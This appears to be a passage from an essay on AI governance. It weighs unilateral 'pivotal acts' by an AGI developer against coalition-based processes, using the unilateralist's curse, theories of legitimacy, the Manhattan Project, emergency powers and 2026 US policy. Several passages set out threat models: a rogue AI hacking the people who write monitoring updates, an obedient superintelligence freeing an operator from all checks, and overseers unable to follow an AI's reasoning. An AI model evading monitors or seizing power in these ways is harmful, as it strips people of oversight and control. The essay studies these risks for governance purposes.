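Yudkowsky replied that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. An "AI immune system" that disables rogue equipment anywhere would have to monitor every computer in the world. He asked what violence its builders would use against countries that refused, whether drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, who would control the drones, and how anyone could be sure that the resulting world dictatorship would stay friendly.

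These are fair questions, and other commenters raised more. One listed four ways the monitoring could fail. The software could be too sensitive and shut down harmless computers, or not sensitive enough and miss a rogue AI. Even very accurate software would become outdated without updates, but regular updates would give a rogue AI a way in, because it could hack the people who write them. An engineer in the same discussion proposed that people review every alarm before the system acts. He also asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia.

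It matters who runs the devices. If each state operates those on its own territory, China loses a data centre to a false alarm there, and the Chinese government can decide whether to keep the system. If one American company operates them all, the same loss is an attack on China. Yudkowsky is right that a process would need coercion, but coercion is less dangerous when several authorities can each refuse to take part.

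Bensinger welcomed pivotal processes but did not want people to rule out pivotal acts. He expected that something fairly local and sudden would be necessary. He worried that plans with many steps and participants would hide their own flaws and encourage design by committee. Such plans might also slow the most careful projects, which he already expected to be slower than their rivals. He pointed out that "safer" can mean either that an actor causes less harm or that less harm occurs overall. When the US Food and Drug Administration held back COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

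Bensinger also suggested a larger version of Arbital's fast researchers, which would be less destructive than burning GPUs. Thousands of software copies of a developer's best thinkers would keep track of AI research everywhere and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. But this would mean that minds chosen by one developer, running on computers it controlled, supervised the rest of the world.

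He also argued that people on Critch's side who see only a 10 per cent chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should still want such acts studied seriously, because treating them as villainy means giving up in the cases where one is needed. That is a good reason for open discussion, which does little of the harm that Critch describes. Rivals have much more reason to race when a developer adopts a plan to attack them than when a university publishes a paper about emergency measures. Governments and scholars can therefore study pivotal acts without any AI company preparing one.

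The blogger Scott Alexander proposed a compromise in which nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but a good person who happens to end up with an AI capable of one should perhaps use it. By then, the person would know that such an AI is possible, that others are probably close behind, and that regulation had failed to prevent even this project. If good teams trusted each other to act well, they would not need to race. Alexander agreed that it would be very dangerous to act with an AI that was not really aligned, but he thought teams could weigh that risk in the normal way, and he asked whether there was any reason to expect them to be systematically biased.

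### The unilateralist's curse

There is reason to expect too much action even from unbiased teams. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects all the others. If each relies on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best.

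Suppose a pivotal act has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone, and acting is wise only if the chance is below 25 per cent. Five teams estimate the chance at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent. Their average is right, but the first two teams will want to go ahead, and either could do so alone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a more familiar case, the winner's curse. The highest bidder at an auction may well have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

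The risk that a harmful act goes ahead by mistake depends on how many actors there are and how many of them must agree. Suppose an act would be harmful, and each of five independent actors has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one. If each is free to act alone, the chance that at least one will act is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With ten actors, it would be 65 per cent. If three of the five must agree, the chance falls to about 0.9 per cent.

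Requiring everyone to agree leads to the opposite mistake, blocking good acts. If an act is good and each of five actors independently has a 90 per cent chance of recognising this, a unanimity rule blocks it 41 per cent of the time.

| Rule for five independent actors | Chance of allowing a harmful act | Chance of blocking a good act |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
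| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority rule looks best here partly because the table leaves out how much harm each mistake would do. If mistakenly acting would only ruin a few companies and mistakenly waiting would kill everyone, it would make sense to let any single actor go ahead, but with a pivotal act either mistake could kill everyone.

The figures also depend on the actors making their mistakes independently. Real developers read the same papers, hire the same kinds of people and train similar models, so they will often be wrong at the same time. Suppose all five share one judgement half the time and judge independently the rest of the time. If any one may act, the chance of allowing a harmful act falls from 41 to about 25 per cent. Under majority rule, it rises from 0.9 to 5.4 per cent. Unanimity blocks a good act 25 per cent of the time instead of 41. If the five always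 shared one judgement, every rule would fail 10 per cent of the time. A vote among AI companies is therefore worth much less than one that includes people with different information and interests.

An actor can also learn something from being the only one who thinks an act is good. Suppose a developer starts with odds of nine to one that an act is good, studies the matter, and concludes that it is. Four others study it and conclude that it is harmful. If each verdict is independent and 90 per cent reliable, each one multiplies or divides the odds by nine, so the developer should end up with odds of 81 to one against. If the other four relied on the same analysis, their verdicts count as one, and the odds return to nine to one in favour.

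Soares and Bensinger could answer that most of the world has not judged the matter because it has barely thought about it, so its inaction is very weak evidence. This may be true of parliaments, but not of critics like Critch, who understand the argument and reject its conclusion. An overconfident developer would also find it easy to believe that nobody else had thought properly about the question.

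To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting on their own when others in the same position disagree. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends lone actors and notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit that the historical record does not support the principle. Many reforms and discoveries began with someone who ignored the majority. But most of those people could do only limited damage if they were wrong, and others could abandon what did not work. The record is also biased on irreversible catastrophes, because nobody would be left to study a case in which a lone actor had destroyed the world.

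### Whether the developer would give up control

An actor who acts alone also has to hand control back afterwards. Soares is confident this would happen mainly because of the character of people who could align a powerful AI, but plenty of very competent people have wanted to rule. He also describes researchers, while the people who give the orders may be executives, investors or generals. Critch's argument adds to the worry, because a plan to shut down rivals by force attracts people who are willing to override others for the greater good, and they may be especially reluctant to let others decide what happens next.

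An obedient superintelligence would free its operator from limits that every ruler faces today. A dictator needs soldiers who will shoot, officials who will collect taxes and workers who will turn up, and he can fall when enough of them refuse. If an AI could do all these jobs and always obeyed, nobody's refusal would matter. Citizens could demand that the developer hand back control, but they would have no way to force it to. The first operators might be sincere, but Friederich's warning that luck with good operators eventually runs out applies to them too.

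Making the world safe also involves decisions about its future. In one version of Yudkowsky's example, tiny machines would melt all large GPU clusters and prevent anyone from building more, which would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock". Whoever controlled the unlock would decide when humanity could have AGI, who could build it and on what terms. The developer would also have to decide what else to prevent. One reader who shared Soares's fear of locking in values noted that torture remains possible in a future left free. The developer would have to either impose a value by preventing torture everywhere or leave it possible, a decision in which the victims would have no part.

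One defender of a global ban on building another AGI thought an AGI could enforce it without prisons or intimidation. Every attempt would fail, like trying to fight gravity. That would be kinder than a police state but harder to correct. People can disobey a bad law and sometimes bring down the government that made it, but they could do neither if disobedience always failed.

The best reply is that the power will exist whether or not this developer uses it. If someone can build an obedient superintelligence, a rival may build one next and not intend to give anything back. A coalition that enforced a ban would need much of the same power. A developer can also limit its own power by building the kind of AI that MIRI favoured in 2017, with no more capability than a few concrete tasks require. A system that could disable dangerous data centres and do little else would be a poor tool for ruling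 a country, and armies, courts and elections would carry on as before.

This is a strong reply to the view that inaction leaves power evenly spread. But it conflicts with Yudkowsky's claim that no weak AI is enough, because the more tightly a developer limits its AI, the less likely the AI is to end the danger. It also gives outsiders no way to tell a trustworthy developer from one that merely promises to hand back control. That promise would be much more credible if others had the means to enforce it before the developer acted.

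### A gradual path through coalitions

In 2026, Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, described a path on which no single actor would need so much power. She worries equally about domination by one actor and about competition that slowly forces everyone to give up whatever does not help them compete. As an alternative to both, she proposes that coalitions of people and AI systems make agreements that benefit every member, and invest some of the gains in defending themselves.

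Such agreements often fail because they are too much trouble to reach. The parties have to find out what is true, work out what they want, settle the terms, and check that everyone keeps to them. Ammann expects AI to make each of these easier. An AI representative could spend far more effort on a negotiation than any human, and tamper-evident sensors and secure hardware could show whether the parties were keeping their promises. The coalition could then pay for protections that markets undersupply, such as secure software, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and early detection of new diseases. Attacking the coalition would become less attractive as its defences improved, and more people would want to join as it grew richer.

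She thinks that existing methods can make AI systems essentially aligned, and she gives selfish reasons why even a very capable one might cooperate. It would lose a lot by attacking a strong coalition, while the universe contains vast resources that nobody has claimed. An AI that wanted to build a more capable successor would also have its own alignment problem, because the successor might not share its goals. It might therefore prefer to advance through tools and cooperation.

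This gives some of the detail that Yudkowsky asked Critch for, especially on why each participant would join. It is less convincing about participants who start with very little. In Ammann's example, Alice has 2 units of resources and Bob has 1, and both amounts double every year, so Bob is always just one year behind. But after ten years Alice has 2,048 units and Bob has 1,024. If Alice were hostile, Bob would care much more about the gap of 1,024 units than about the one-year delay.

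Ammann acknowledges that her path depends on fairly gradual progress and several serious competitors, both of which she expects for at least a few more years. She noted that at least three leading companies were taking turns at the front, with others close behind. She concedes that her account might not help much if one actor suddenly pulled far ahead. Her path also depends on defence being easier than attack. She guesses that it is, and thinks there may be little anyone can do if it is not. Soares and Bensinger would say that a pivotal act is needed most in that case.

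### The beliefs that divide the two sides

Soares and Critch both want to keep a small group from deciding humanity's future, and both believe that uncontrolled AGI development could end in extinction. They disagree mostly about what is likely to happen.

The case for acting alone depends heavily on whether AGI arrives suddenly. Bensinger sees AGI as an invention that does not work until one day it does. He also expects a system that can do excellent physics to be capable of chemistry and biology, because the sciences require many of the same kinds of reasoning. If he is right, developers may have few alarming but harmless capabilities to show governments beforehand, and Critch's plan to persuade outsiders will have little time to work. If progress is smoother, each new system gives people another chance to react.

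The two sides also disagree about whether many small improvements can add up to safety. In the comments on *pivotal acts means something specific*, a post defending the strict definition of the term, one participant argued that AGI is unlike anything before it, and that people who trust a general rule about complex systems will get no warning when they meet the exception. Another replied that armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down, but that engineers mostly make nuclear plants safe by adding many layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to the next. The comparison is helpful if early AI failures are small enough to learn from, but not if the first serious one kills everyone.

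In the discussion of Critch's second post, Bensinger estimated that, if the future was saved, there was about a 2 to 5 per cent chance that a pivotal process would be what saved it. His main opponent there gave deliberately planned pivotal acts about the same chance of being the solution. Their estimates were so far apart that neither was likely to be persuaded by hearing one more drawback of his own preferred route.

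Their views of governments also differ, though the MIRI side has changed its position, at least in practice. MIRI now puts its main effort into persuading major governments to halt AI development, so it must think they have some chance of acting in time. It may have lost hope in alignment more than it has gained confidence in governments. Either way, it is now harder to argue that institutions are certain to fail and that a developer should therefore act alone.

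The remaining disagreements are about whether a leading developer could trust its own AI and whether defence will keep up with attack. Nobody can settle either in advance, but the harm from preparing for the wrong case depends on who prepares. A developer that plans to act alone will have made the race more dangerous needlessly if progress turns out to be gradual. If governments prepare emergency measures and never need them, they will mostly have wasted money, provided they keep those measures under control. This favours Critch's division of labour, in which public authorities prepare for the emergency and AI companies do not.

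The case against acting alone does not cover a developer that discovers, with only days to spare, that it alone can prevent a catastrophe. Acting could be justified if outside experts had checked its evidence and agreed, and no government would act. With more time, the developer could ask for permission first.

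## Who has the authority to approve a pivotal project

A developer with time to ask for permission would first have to know whom to ask. Its own board could decide within days, but only on behalf of the company. A parliament could decide on behalf of one country. The United Nations includes nearly every country but has difficulty getting them to comply with its decisions.

### Justified acts and legitimate ones

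Good enough reasons justify an act, but they do not make it legitimate. Suppose a walker takes a stranger's boat to rescue a drowning child. Almost everyone would approve, but the owner could still demand the boat back afterwards, and the walker would gain no right to decide who uses the lake. A developer that ended the acute risk period without permission would at best be in the same position. It would owe other people an explanation and probably compensation, and it would have no better claim than anyone else to make the next decision.

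An institution can also have the right to make a decision that is unjustified. If a parliament passes a foolish budget, for example, citizens should still pay the tax while they campaign against it.

Legitimacy also has practical value. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) that an arrangement can coordinate people only while they accept it. Once they regard it as illegitimate, they resist it, get round it or withdraw. A pivotal project that nobody had approved would therefore need more surveillance and force than an approved one to make the world equally safe.

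### Actual and hypothetical consent

Actual consent means agreeing to something, while hypothetical consent means that someone would agree if asked. A Pareto improvement is weak evidence of hypothetical consent and no evidence of actual consent, because it shows at most that everyone would have a reason to agree. In the example of the three citizens, B had a reason to accept the amended plan, but could have refused and held out for a larger transfer, which C could have afforded.

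The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin remarked that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If a neighbour sells your house for twice its value while you are on holiday, you might well have accepted the price, but the neighbour had no right to sell it. Hypothetical consent is most convincing when nobody can ask the person, as when doctors operate on an unconscious patient because waiting could kill her. A pivotal project might face an emergency in its last week, but its leaders would have had years before that to ask for consent.

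John Locke thought that people also consent tacitly, for example by travelling on a country's roads. David Hume replied that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's rule merely by not jumping into the sea. This applies even more clearly to a pivotal project, because people who object to it can't leave the planet. People also don't agree to a company's plans for the world just by using its chatbot.

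No project could obtain the actual consent of all eight billion people, and no government has even the actual consent of all its own citizens. Most theories of legitimacy therefore require something less.

### Three accounts of legitimate authority

Under John Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy, as Rost (2026) summarises it in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, political power is legitimate only if its holders exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Those in power must also be able to defend their use of it with reasons accessible to all citizens.

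A pivotal project would therefore need a legal basis that its leaders had not invented and a public justification for its actions. "This prevents human extinction" is a reason that a Catholic and an atheist can both weigh. "This opens the way to a civilisation of uploaded minds" is much less suitable, because it assumes a view of the good life that many reasonable people reject. Rost adds that an AI whose reasoning is opaque to citizens undermines public justification altogether. A developer that followed its AI's advice could not publicly justify its actions if no person could follow the AI's reasoning. Rawls's principle is also hard to apply beyond one country, because he wrote it for citizens who share a constitution and there is no world constitution.

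Joseph Raz's theory is more favourable to a pivotal project because it does not require consent. On his account, someone has authority over you if following their directives, rather than your own judgement, would make you better at doing what you already have reason to do. For example, a patient may do better by taking the dose a pharmacist recommends than by choosing one alone. Almost every AI developer has reason to avoid a catastrophe, and a well-informed safety body might be better at avoiding one than developers acting separately.

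But on Raz's account, an authority is legitimate only within the service it provides. A body that was good at recognising dangerous training runs would have a right to stop them, but not to decide how people should live afterwards. Raz also excludes matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and the long-run future of humanity may well be one. Rost points out that people must also be able to assess the authority's record. A pivotal act happens only once, so whoever carries it out will have no record of successful pivotal acts.

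*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, proposes a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They considered worldwide democracy out of reach for now, and the consent of states too weak on its own because many governments do not represent their people. So they asked for the continuing consent of democratic states. The body must also respect basic human rights, provide benefits that the available alternatives cannot, and keep to its own declared goals and procedures. Outsiders must have enough information to judge it, and must be able to challenge its goals as well as its performance.

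Openness would probably be the hardest of these conditions for a pivotal project to meet. MIRI's description of an adequate project included keeping research secret, which is sensible if published designs would help a reckless rival. A project could still publish its risk assessments and decision-making rules. The emphasis on democratic states causes a different problem. China's consent would add little legitimacy by this standard, but a project that China opposed could intensify the race it was supposed to end.

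### An argument that no project is fully authorised

Some prominent researchers, Rost reports, regard building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent as an impermissible imposition. A version of that claim for pivotal projects has three premises:

1. Anyone who imposes a grave risk on everyone is exercising political power.
2. Such power needs authorisation from the people subject to it, or from their representatives.
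3. No existing body represents all of them.
4. So no pivotal project is now fully authorised.

Ordinary innovation is a serious problem for the first premise. Nobody voted on the steam engine, the car or the internet, though each changed nearly everyone's life and cars have killed tens of millions of people. A factory owner who poisons a river may wrong the people downstream, but he does not govern them. The law deals with such risks through safety rules and damages. Very little would have been invented if inventors had needed everyone's approval.

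Defenders of the premise can reply that governments could regulate cars as the harm became clear, whereas nobody could regulate AI after human extinction. That is a good reason to treat the risk of extinction as exceptional, but imposing that risk doesn't make someone a ruler.

Another reason a pivotal act is political is that whoever carries it out stops everyone in the world from building certain machines and enforces the ban against people who disagree. Governments make and enforce prohibitions, so the act would be an exercise of political power even if it carried no risk. It is less clear that a company exercises political power when it trains a dangerous system without any plan to stop others. Even so, governments already require licences for nuclear reactors and approval for trials of new drugs, without treating either activity as an exercise of political power.

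Raz's theory is the best reason to reject the second premise. An engineer who finds that a village well is poisoned can fence it off without a vote, because the villagers already have good reason not to drink from it. But the villagers can test the water the next day, whereas the danger in a pivotal project is disputed and the developer holds much of the evidence. Knowing better does not automatically give someone a right to rule, and the philosopher David Estlund calls the belief that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". The premise is therefore reasonable with an exception for when there is no time to ask people, which should cover only what is necessary until they can be asked.

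The third premise is true only if representation has to be much better than the UN General Assembly's. The Assembly has 193 member states, and almost everyone alive is a citizen of one of them. But Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and many of the governments voting have never won a free election. National parliaments are imperfectly representative too, since children and most foreign residents can't vote, yet few people conclude that a national budget lacks authority. Still, requiring much better representation seems fair when the decision could kill everyone.

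The conclusion follows, but the word "fully" limits what it means in practice. A project that several elected parliaments had approved after public debate would have far more authority than one that only a company's board had approved, though neither would have the consent of all humanity. The argument also applies to a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which would bind everyone and might lead to the deaths of people whom better medicine could have saved. People could lift a ban later, which may be a good reason to prefer one, but it would still lack full authorisation.

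### Five bodies that might give approval

| Body | Whom it can bind | Source of its mandate | Expertise | Speed | Who can revoke its approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | The company | Shareholders or a founding charter | Close knowledge of the system, but a financial interest in it | Days | The board, or those who appoint it |
| Head of government | People and firms in one country, within existing law | Election, in a democracy | Civil servants and intelligence agencies | Hours to days | A successor, the legislature or the courts |
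| National legislature | The same people and firms, through new law | Election, in a democracy | Hearings and staff, few specialists | Months to years | The legislature itself |
| Coalition of states | Its members | A treaty that its members ratify | Its members' combined experts | Years to set up, perhaps days to act | Its members, by vote or withdrawal |
| United Nations body | Up to 193 states | The UN Charter and member governments | Recruited or borrowed from members | Weeks to years | The body itself, subject to any veto |

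A board's power to stop its company from pursuing a pivotal project is valuable, but its approval does little to authorise the project. Shareholders have no right to endanger strangers, so they cannot give their directors that right.

A head of government has a better claim and can act almost as fast. But voters rarely elect a president with a pivotal project in mind, and one person can be badly wrong. A legislature is slower, partly because it has to hear the opposition, but being heard gives the losing side some reason to accept the result. It doesn't have to judge the technical questions itself. As Rost notes, democracies already delegate decisions to central banks, courts and regulators without electing their members. This works because the legislature can monitor these bodies and take its power back. Lawmakers could likewise set the conditions for a pivotal project and let an expert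 agency decide whether the project had met them. Rost warns that such delegation breaks down if the delegate is a superintelligence, because it would understand the lawmakers far better than they understood it.

No national body can authorise a risk on behalf of foreigners. A coalition of countries has a stronger claim to authority, especially if it includes those most likely to build a rival system. Among UN bodies, only the Security Council could impose a decision on every member state, which would take nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members. If the Council approved a project without a time limit, any permanent member could veto a later resolution to withdraw the approval. Making the approval lapse unless the Council renewed it would instead let any permanent member end the project by vetoing the renewal.

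The power to revoke approval is of little use after an irreversible act, so whoever gives approval should give it in stages, with separate permission to train the system, to use it inside the project and to carry out the act. The most that a project could realistically obtain today is probably a law passed by the host country's legislature and the agreement of several other states, including the host country's main rival. Billions of people would still have no say, but this would be much better than a board resolution.

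### The Manhattan Project

The closest precedent is the American atomic bomb project, which needed only President Franklin Roosevelt's approval to start. In October 1941, two months before the United States entered the Second World War, he agreed to an urgent effort to find out whether a bomb was possible. He confined policy questions to himself and five others: his vice-president, the secretary of war, the army's chief of staff and two science administrators. The following year he approved full-scale construction.

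Congress paid for nearly all of the Manhattan Project, about two billion dollars, mostly without knowing what the money was for. The War Department hid the spending in larger budget items and told a handful of congressional leaders about the project in 1944. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about the project's enormous factories in 1943 but dropped the matter at the secretary of war's request. He received his first full briefing in April 1945, nearly two weeks after becoming president. The army did not warn people living near the first test site in New Mexico, and afterwards announced that an ammunition store had exploded.

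One check did come from abroad. In the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943, Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, promised that neither country would use the bomb against the other. Each country would also need the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information about it to third parties. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian supervised the cooperation. Britain let the American president decide what industrial and commercial benefits it should have after the war.

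The United States kept to the requirement for British consent. On 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test, British representatives formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan. A foreign veto was therefore compatible with a fast and secret project. But it was a weak safeguard, because Churchill gave his approval without consulting his full cabinet.

The secrecy also weakened the agreement. In 1946 Congress, which had not seen it, passed a law that largely ended nuclear cooperation with Britain. Senior senators learned of the British veto in 1947 and objected strongly, and Britain gave it up in January 1948. If leaders secretly promise each other to share the benefits of superintelligence, their successors and parliaments may also fail to honour the promise.

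The government could have told a few members of Congress about the project in 1942, as it did two years later without disaster. Supporters of the secrecy could fairly say that a public debate would have alerted Germany, but a private briefing would not have required one. The original reason for haste was also gone by the end of 1944, when Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The work continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason. Nobody outside the project was responsible for deciding whether the emergency that had justified it was over.

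### Emergency powers

In an emergency, a consul of the Roman Republic would name another man dictator, usually at the Senate's request, and the dictator had to step down within six months. The person who declared the emergency did not normally receive the extra power. But in the first century BC Sulla and then Caesar, who commanded their own armies, took the office without the six-month limit, and nobody was strong enough to impose it on them. An obedient superintelligence could make its operator just as hard to restrain, so a time limit on a pivotal project would be useful only if someone else kept the means to enforce it.

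The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that emergency powers should become harder to extend the longer they last. The executive could act alone for a week or two, after which it would need a majority of the legislature to continue for two months. The next two months would require 60 per cent, the two after that 70 per cent, and any further extension 80 per cent. By then, a little over a fifth of legislators could end the emergency powers. That gives the opposition real power, though it might also let a small group end a measure that was still necessary.

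The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, contains an emergency power designed for AI. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, describes the July version. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on a fresh finding. The secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met its conditions or the danger passed. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington.

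These are good protections for the developer, and the automatic expiry is better than what many emergency laws provide. The main weakness is that the same official declares, renews and ends the emergency. The summary mentions no limit on renewals. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text from Rep. Trahan's office, defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which leaves a lot to the secretary's judgement. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and to expand. The national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 supports this warning, since presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades.

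The bill lets the secretary stop a project. A power to authorise a pivotal act would need stricter limits, because its expiry after 90 days would not undo an act carried out on the first day. The law could limit the first response to reversible measures, such as cutting a data centre's electricity for a month, and leave any later decision to destroy equipment to a legislature. It should also require some of the evidence of an emergency to come from someone other than the developer that wants to act.

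### Who could refuse permission in late 2026

No law in force in the United States or the European Union in late 2026 appears to have required a company to get permission before building a more capable AI, though several bills would have required it.

| Measure | Status | Main power | Can anyone use it to refuse permission to build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Companies promise internal controls and audits | No |
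| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Requires safety audits | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Fines, and restriction or recall of a model | No, but the Commission can keep a model off the EU market |
| US-China dialogue | Under way | Exchange of views, alerts about incidents | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Emergency suspension of development or use | Yes, temporarily |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Unpublished in September | Blocks the release of unsafe models | No, only to release |
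| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal | Shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in both houses | Pauses advanced development until a federal safety agency exists | Yes |

Six leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all artificial intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the Accord's four layers: internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The Accord says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement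 mechanism, and that Trump called it "morally binding".

The administration has since added dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. If these audits are honest, directors will find it harder to ignore a dangerous model. But the company chooses the auditor, and its directors decide what to do about the findings.

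In June Trump had also ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before release. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that the White House had not published the rules. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations objected that government review of such models itself needs public oversight. They are right by Rawls's standard, since citizens can't endorse or reject rules they can't read. The government may have good reason to keep some tests secret, but that hardly justifies concealing who decides and on what grounds.

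American states have gone further in making duties compulsory. Crowell & Moring describe a wave of state laws that require transparency plans and critical incident reports, to which Illinois has added safety audits. An auditor can find that a developer has broken its own safety rules, but the audit requirement does not oblige the developer to wait for approval.

The European Commission has more power than any of these bodies except the export authorities. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the provider withdraw it. These sanctions are serious for a company that wants European customers, but a company running a pivotal project may not want customers at all. If it used its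 most capable system only for its own research, it would largely escape the Act.

The Senate draft has the same gap. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators want to impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe releases. Companies could challenge a block in court. Blocking a release would protect the public from a dangerous product, but the developer could still keep the system and use it to disable its rivals' data centres. The FRONTIER Act is better suited to that danger because its emergency orders also cover internal use.

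The bill's future is uncertain. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November without releasing the full text. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, and Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes.

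The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do the most to make developers wait. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, which is broader than the usual meaning and might cover some systems already in use. Even if the bill passed, it could not authorise anything on behalf of people outside the United States.

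The export licence for AI chips is the one American power that already resembles a building permit. Lau and colleagues write that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. On 16 November it issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The department can slow a foreign project considerably by refusing licences. Its strongest control is therefore over people who cannot vote in American elections, while an American company can buy the same chips at home without a licence.

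Some people in the industry have also called for a slower pace. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic can delay its own models, as it did in November, but no chief executive can refuse permission to a competitor. Companies that agree to slow down together may also break antitrust law, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The suits may fail, but competitors are badly placed to regulate their own market, and a public body would have a much better claim to set the same pace.

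Laboratory employees who call for pacing have no formal authority over it, but they can refuse to work. A project that depends on a few hundred specialists might have to take a refusal more seriously than an audit. Employees will lose this influence if AI takes over more of the research.

The United States and China, the two countries most likely to lead, have only agreed to talk. In September they agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments said the dialogue was meant to "exchange views" on risks and benefits, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and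 competition* (2026).

At Shenzhen, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". If both governments kept to the agreement, it would rule out a military AI carrying out a pivotal act on its own initiative, but either president could still order one. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

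### Drexler's coercive cooperation

If neither government can authorise a project for the other, and talks produce little, one of them might try pressure. *Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) defends a form of pressure intended to benefit the country being pressured. In its simple table of payoffs, each power gets 95 if both settle for defence. If one dominates the other, the winner gets 100 and the loser −100. If both pursue domination, each faces a gamble between those two outcomes. At even odds the gamble is worth 0, and a country would need a better than 97.5 per cent chance of winning to prefer it to a certain 95.

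Drexler thinks governments race anyway because they do not believe the cooperative outcome is possible. He argues that advanced AI could make it possible by designing and building defences on a huge scale, and by verifying that each side's forces are defensive. The remaining obstacles would be ignorance, institutions organised around winning, and distrust. Coercive cooperation means pressing the other side to overcome these obstacles. He advises against open confrontation because that side's own analysts may already agree with the proposal. He also expects the transition to happen in small steps, with arms companies and military laboratories turning to defensive work.

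Drexler borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. In a threat, one side promises to punish the other, often at a cost to itself. In a warning, it describes what will happen, or what it would do in its own interest anyway. Drexler prefers to warn that an arms race may destroy both countries, because warnings are easier to believe and less provocative than threats.

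Under Drexler's payoffs, each side still has a reason to cheat. If one side cooperates, the other can raise its own payoff from 95 to 100 by secretly seeking domination, so both need verification even after they know that cooperation is possible. If discovery in time would return both sides to the even gamble, which is worth 0, cheating would be a bad bet when the chance of discovery was above 5 per cent. Drexler admits that his figures may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an adversary. If winning were worth 200, the even gamble would be worth 50, and the chance of discovery would have to exceed 70 per cent to make cheating a bad bet. The potential victim would want much better odds of discovery than either, since undetected cheating would reduce its payoff from 95 to −100.

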